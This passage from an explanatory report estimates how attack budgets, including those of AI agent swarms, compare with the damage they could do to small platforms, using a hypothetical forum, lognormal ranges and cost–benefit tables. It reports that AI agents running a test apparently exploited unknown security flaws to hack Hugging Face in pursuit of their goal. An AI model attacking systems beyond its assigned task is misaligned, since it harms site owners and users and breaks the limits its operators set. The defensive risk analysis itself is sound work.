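Smaller organisations were already being hit more often before AI could do this work. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) analysed public records of security incidents from 2008 to 2024 and found that the yearly chance of an incident more than doubled for firms with less than $100 million in revenue and fell by a third for firms with over $100 billion. The institute can only speculate about why. Small companies are still targeted less often than larger ones, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), which suggests that attackers weigh the payoff against the effort.

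A profit-seeker also stops when the next attempt would cost more than it is expected to return. Suppose an attacker could steal $6,000 from a site and each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's hardest test. The first attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, so it is worth $600 on average. If it fails, the site is probably harder than it looked, so a second attempt might have a 3 percent chance, worth $180, and a third a 1 percent chance, worth $60. The attacker should stop after two failed attempts, having spent $336, even if it has $1 million left.

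### When the agents have an assigned goal

The profit formula would have predicted no attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no way to make money from the attack. Yet they used at least three previously unknown security flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A criminal would probably have saved flaws like these for a profitable target.

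For agents like these, the limit is the budget of the run:

attack budget = agents × cost per agent-day × days until the run stops × share of effort aimed at the platform

If 1,000 agents at $100 a day run for five days and aim 2 percent of their effort at one site, the attack budget is $10,000. If the site is the only obstacle to finishing the task, the share could approach 100 percent and the budget $500,000. The budget doesn't depend on the site's commercial value. An agent with tokens left has no financial reason to stop, because it can't keep them.

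People also attack for reasons other than money. Carlini and colleagues list curiosity, ideology, disruption, trade secrets and national security. Applying the profit formula to such an attacker will set the budget too low, perhaps at zero. A better estimate is based on how much the attacker can spend and how much it wants the result.

### A small forum that thinks it is a poor target

LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI researchers, is a useful example because its staff have discussed the question openly. In April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, a site administrator posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. The post explains that a small team runs the site and often chooses speed over security. It warns members not to keep highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages.

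The administrator argues that the site is a low-value target. It doesn't store members' card details or much else that large criminal operations look for. After a breach, software would most likely scan the database for passwords, cryptocurrency keys and API keys, and ignore the rest. Someone with a grudge might want to read an enemy's messages, but most people don't commit crimes over grudges. The administrator also estimates that well under half of stolen datasets ever circulate publicly.

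Several replies challenge this. One points out that API keys are a reason to attack, since thieves can use them to pay for more hacking. This had already happened on a small scale when an intruder used an old cloud key belonging to the site to generate millions of tokens. Others mention blackmail and political activism as motives, and note that AI researchers' drafts and messages could interest a spy or a hostile AI. The site's code is also public, which makes its flaws easier to find.

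The replies about AI researchers weaken the low-value argument most, because that argument covers only what a thief could sell. Stolen keys, the subject of another reply, are easier to price. A breach at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed API keys and private messages along with the data of more than 25,000 accounts, according to the OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026). A forum for people who build AI tools might hold fewer keys, but it would probably hold some.

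Suppose a similar forum has 20 working keys in its members' messages, and each would provide $300 of use at list price before somebody noticed, for a total of $6,000. A thief who resells access at 10 percent of list price would get $600, while a swarm that uses the keys itself would get $6,000 worth of use. To break even at $168 per attempt, the thief needs a 28 percent chance of success and the swarm needs a 2.8 percent chance. If each attempt cost one-thirteenth as much, those thresholds would fall to about 2.2 percent and 0.2 percent.

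The low-value argument is therefore much weaker against a swarm that needs compute than against an ordinary thief. It also depends on every key being ordinary, since a single uncapped key like the one stolen from METR, which provided $600,000 of use, would be worth 100 times as much as all 20 keys combined.

### Three budgets

The security literature already sorts attackers by budget. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, use five tiers:

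| Budget for one operation | People and time | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | One person, several days | Hobbyists |
| Up to $10,000 | One professional, several weeks | Individual criminals |
| Up to $1 million | Ten professionals, several months | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies |
| Up to $10 million | 100 specialists, one year | Many state-backed groups |
| Up to $1 billion | 1,000 specialists, several years | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

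AI has weakened the link between money and skill in these tiers but has not removed it. An attacker can now buy some of the expertise by paying for model tokens, but in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones, and none in the top category.

Comparing three attacker budgets is enough for a small forum. The forum here is worth $500 a day to its owner and members, as in the earlier flooding example, and has 5,000 active members. All the losses below are calculated from invented figures like these.

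With $100, a hobbyist or someone with a grudge could submit about 6,700 spam posts at 1.5 cents each. If moderators read every post, at 25 cents each, the forum loses about $1,700. The same $100 might instead pay for a short break-in attempt, which could succeed if the forum had not fixed a basic security flaw.

With $10,000, a professional criminal or a modest swarm could pay for 59 break-in attempts at $168 each. The attempts all face the same defences, so their chances of success are not independent, but one success is plausible on a site with weak security. Clean-up might then take 200 hours at $50 an hour, or $10,000. If every active member spent ten minutes changing passwords and checking messages, that time would add about $42,000 at the same rate. Including $6,000 of stolen keys, the total damage is about $58,000.

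Spending the same $10,000 on spam could in theory do more harm. About $126 of posts would close the forum for three days and cause $2,100 of damage, so $10,000 would pay for 79 closures, which would cause $166,000 of damage. In practice, the owner would start approving new members by hand after the first few closures, and the attacker would have to find another way in.

An organised group, an intelligence service or a swarm with an assigned goal could keep attacking for months with $1 million. At worst, the owner gives up and closes the forum. If it would otherwise have lasted another five years, its members lose service worth about $912,000, and adding the damage from the break-in brings the total to $970,000.

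| Attack budget | Likely attacker | Main result | Damage | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Hobbyist, person with a grudge | 6,700 spam posts | $1,700 | 17 |
| $10,000 | Professional criminal, modest swarm | One successful break-in | $58,000 | 6 |
| $1 million | Organised group, state, swarm with a goal | The forum closes for good | $970,000 | 1 |

Leverage falls as the budget rises because the damage a small site can suffer is limited. An attacker who wants money would not spend $1 million on this forum, and one who wants to cause harm could do more elsewhere. The exception is an attacker who wants something the forum happens to hold, such as an AI researcher's unpublished ideas. The damage then falls mostly on people outside the forum, and the table does not include it.

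It also leaves out the harm of exposure. One commenter on the LessWrong post stressed that a leak can't be undone, and proposed emailing users their old messages and then deleting the messages from the site. Someone on the site's team objected that people expect to find their old conversations when they return, and put the chance of an attacker publishing everyone's messages below 5 percent. A dollar figure for the damage would not settle that disagreement, because the two sides value the messages differently.

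### Combining uncertain figures

Each of these sums uses a single best guess. When the inputs might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, it is better to give each a range and calculate how often one quantity would exceed the other. A convenient way is to assume that each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The best guess is then as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

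Suppose that a swarm's compute has a median value of $1 million, with a 90 percent chance of lying within a factor of 10 either way ($100,000 to $10 million). The damage has a median of $10 million and is much less certain, with a 90 percent chance of lying within a factor of 100 ($100,000 to $1 billion). If the two are independent, the calculation has four steps:

1. Convert to powers of ten. The median compute is 10⁶ dollars and the median damage is 10⁷, so on the log scale they are 6 and 7.
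2. Find the standard deviations. On a bell curve, 90 percent of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. A factor of 10 is one unit on the log scale, so the standard deviation for compute is 1 ÷ 1.645 = 0.608. A factor of 100 is two units, so for damage it is 1.216.
3. Subtract compute from damage. The average difference is 7 − 6 = 1. For independent quantities the squares of the standard deviations add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.608² + 1.216²) = 1.36.
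4. Find how often the difference is below zero. Zero is 1 ÷ 1.36 = 0.74 standard deviations below the average, and 23 percent of a bell curve lies below that point.

The compute is worth more than the damage about 23 percent of the time, even though the median damage is ten times the median value of the compute.

The mean damage is far above the median. For a lognormal distribution:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

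Here σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, which is 1.216 × 2.303 = 2.80. Half of its square is 3.92, and e^3.92 is about 50. The mean damage is therefore 50 × $10 million, or about $500 million.

Both results are correct, but they have different uses. The damage is less than $500 million in 92 percent of cases, but the worst 5 percent, in which it exceeds $1 billion, account for 88 percent of the mean. The 23 percent figure is useful for judging whether a particular swarm has probably done more harm than its compute was worth, while insurers and governments need the mean, as they do for losses from break-ins.

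The mean is also very sensitive to the assumed range. If the damage estimate might be wrong by a factor of 50 instead of 100, the mean drops to about $170 million. With a factor of 200, it rises to $1.8 billion. Few estimators could say which of these ranges is right. If the damage could never exceed $1 billion, the mean would be about $110 million.

### What correlation changes

Compute and damage are probably positively correlated, because a larger swarm can usually do more harm and an estimator who overcounts the agents will overestimate both. This correlation reduces the uncertainty in the comparison, so in step 3 the estimator subtracts 2 × correlation × 0.608 × 1.216 before taking the square root.

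| Correlation | Chance that compute exceeds damage | 90 percent range for damage ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 0.06 to 1,700 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.19 to 540 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.66 to 150 |

The correlation between compute and damage doesn't change the mean damage of $500 million, which depends only on the damage distribution. The correlation could also be negative, because a well-funded swarm might consist mostly of lawful agents and so do less harm. At a correlation of −0.5, the chance that the value of the compute exceeds the damage rises to 27 percent.

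Compute and damage are linked partly by definition, because damage includes the owner's loss, sG. When s is 1, the true chance that compute exceeds damage is zero, even if comparing the curves gives a higher figure. An estimator can avoid this mistake by giving harm and clean-up their own ranges and adding sG to them in each simulated case.

### How well such estimates have done

Professional risk analysts work in much the same way. IT Magazine's *Putting Numbers on Cyber Risk* describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as the most widely used method. Analysts using it break a risk into parts, give each part a range and simulate the result. They must first name who acts, what is at stake, what happens and over what period, as in "a criminal steals members' API keys within twelve months" rather than "hackers might attack the forum".

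The lognormal assumption also has some support. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2022* (2022) fitted a lognormal curve to 1,893 recorded losses and found a good match up to about $1 billion, above which real losses were larger than the curve predicted. In the institute's 2025 figures, the median loss from 2015 to 2024 was $603,000 and the 95th percentile was $32 million. A lognormal curve through those two points has a mean of $11 million, which is close enough to the recorded mean of $14 million for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

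Estimates of trends have been less stable. In 2022, the institute found no significant change in the median loss over two decades. In 2025, it reported that the median had risen 15-fold since 2008, to almost $3 million.

Losses also depend on the victim's size. For firms with revenue below $100 million, the median loss was $357,000 and the 95th percentile was $9.1 million. The invented forum's $58,000 is lower still, which is plausible because the forum has little revenue and because public records over-represent incidents large enough to report. In a study of 10,402 insurance claims described by Carrier Management (2025), large companies made only 2 percent of the claims but accounted for more than half of the cost, so their average claim was at least 49 times as expensive as that of a small or medium-sized firm.

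Losses can also be estimated from insurance prices, because insurers lose money if they charge too little. Woods, Moore and Simpson's *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (2021) inferred from these prices that a retailer with $50 million in revenue has an expected liability loss of $428,000. The retailer's chance of losing between $100,000 and $10 million in a year is 2.3 percent. Even if every such loss were $10 million, these losses would add $230,000 to the expected loss, and losses under $100,000 could add at most $98,000. At least $100,000 of the expected loss must therefore come from losses above $10 million, which most retailers of that size will never experience.

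The effect of a defence is harder to measure than the size of past losses, so claimed percentage reductions in risk deserve more caution. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, that simple statistical comparisons can give spurious results. For example, firms that expect attacks may spend more on security and also suffer more incidents, which would make the spending look harmful.

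### Common errors

Six mistakes account for many bad comparisons between compute and damage, and each leaves a recognisable sign.

- Mixing list price with provider's cost. The ratio in dollars disagrees with the ratio in GPU-hours or tokens. At a 70 percent margin, valuing the swarm's compute at list price and the defender's at cost shifts the result by a factor of 3.3.
- Counting access as possession. The estimate gives a number of chips but no number of hours. Control of 1,000 chips might be worth nothing or $95 million, depending on how long the swarm can use them.
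- Multiplying attempts by the average loss. The total exceeds the worst attack on record. If each of the 5,952 break-in attempts that $1 million buys caused the $14 million mean loss, the damage would be $83 billion, about eight times that of NotPetya. Most attempts fail, and the mean reflects a few very large victims.
- Ignoring the cap on flooding damage. The damage keeps rising in proportion to the number of posts, long after the site would have closed. In the earlier flooding example, this mistake gives $250,000 instead of $2,100.
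- Using last year's prices. The estimate gives no date, or describes an attack as too expensive on the strength of an old test. With a 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI, a cost that is a year old is more than ten times too high.
- Treating a lack of known cases as evidence. The estimate sets a probability at or near zero because a search found nothing.

People also make the third error when they multiply the number of stolen records by a fixed cost. The Cyentia Institute describes a claim of $5 trillion in losses, calculated by multiplying 33 billion records by $150 each. A quarter of real incidents cost less than $8 per record, and another quarter cost more than $4,376. Large breaches tend to cost far less per record than small ones.

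The last error is the hardest to correct, because nobody knows how many cases are missing. A 2024 RAND report says that victims often take years to discover advanced attackers. Many national security experts told its researchers that the public never learns of most attacks by well-funded states. Even ordinary incidents take time to appear in records. The Cyentia Institute's records showed a sharp drop in incidents at the end of 2024, but a separate search of news and other sources found more than 3,500 in that quarter, enough to fill the gap.

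If an estimator watches n similar sites for a year and sees no attacks, the true annual rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 percent confidence. For 100 forums, this limit is 3 percent, or 6 percent if only half of all attacks become known. This limit assumes that conditions stay the same, so a year without attacks before a new model's release is little evidence about the year after.

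### Decisions that survive a factor of ten

An estimate this rough is still good enough for making a decision if the benefit is more than ten times the cost or less than a tenth of it. Four choices for the invented forum show when that is the case. The calculations use an assumed 5 percent yearly chance of a break-in that costs $58,000, a 1 percent chance of losing the whole site, and a 1 percent chance of losing $25,000 because someone steals the forum's own API key.

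| Choice | Yearly cost | Expected yearly benefit | Benefit ÷ cost | Survives an error of ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a spending cap that really stops the key | $5 | $245 | 49 | Yes, do it |
| Keep an offline backup | $200 | $9,100 | 46 | Yes, do it |
| Audit the code with AI and repair the flaws | $1,168 | $1,450 | 1.2 | No |
| Hire a full-time security engineer | $150,000 | At most $2,900 from fewer break-ins | 0.02 | Yes, don't |

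The audit is the only close call. It costs $168 for one test plus 20 hours of repairs at $50 an hour, and its benefit is calculated on the assumption that it halves the chance of a break-in. This resembles the LessWrong administrator's position. According to the post, the team had no immediate plans to change anything but might commission an audit if the price fell far enough. Someone on the team replied that some checking with AI was already under way. Because the call is close, better estimates of the site's own risk are worth paying for.

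A platform can often choose between two defences more safely than it can decide how much to spend. If both defences reduce the same loss, an error in estimating that loss affects them equally, and the one that costs less per unit of risk reduced is still the better buy. A platform can therefore reasonably decide to limit new accounts before it buys more moderation, even if it can't estimate the cost of a flood to within a factor of ten.

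Other decisions need more precise estimates. An insurer can't set a premium from a mean that moves between $170 million and $1.8 billion when the assumed range changes slightly. A regulator who exempted every swarm with less than $1 million of compute would need to know the value of a swarm's compute to much better than a factor of ten. In the lognormal example, the ratio of damage to compute value could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1,700, so it doesn't show whether this swarm's compute was worth more or less than the damage.
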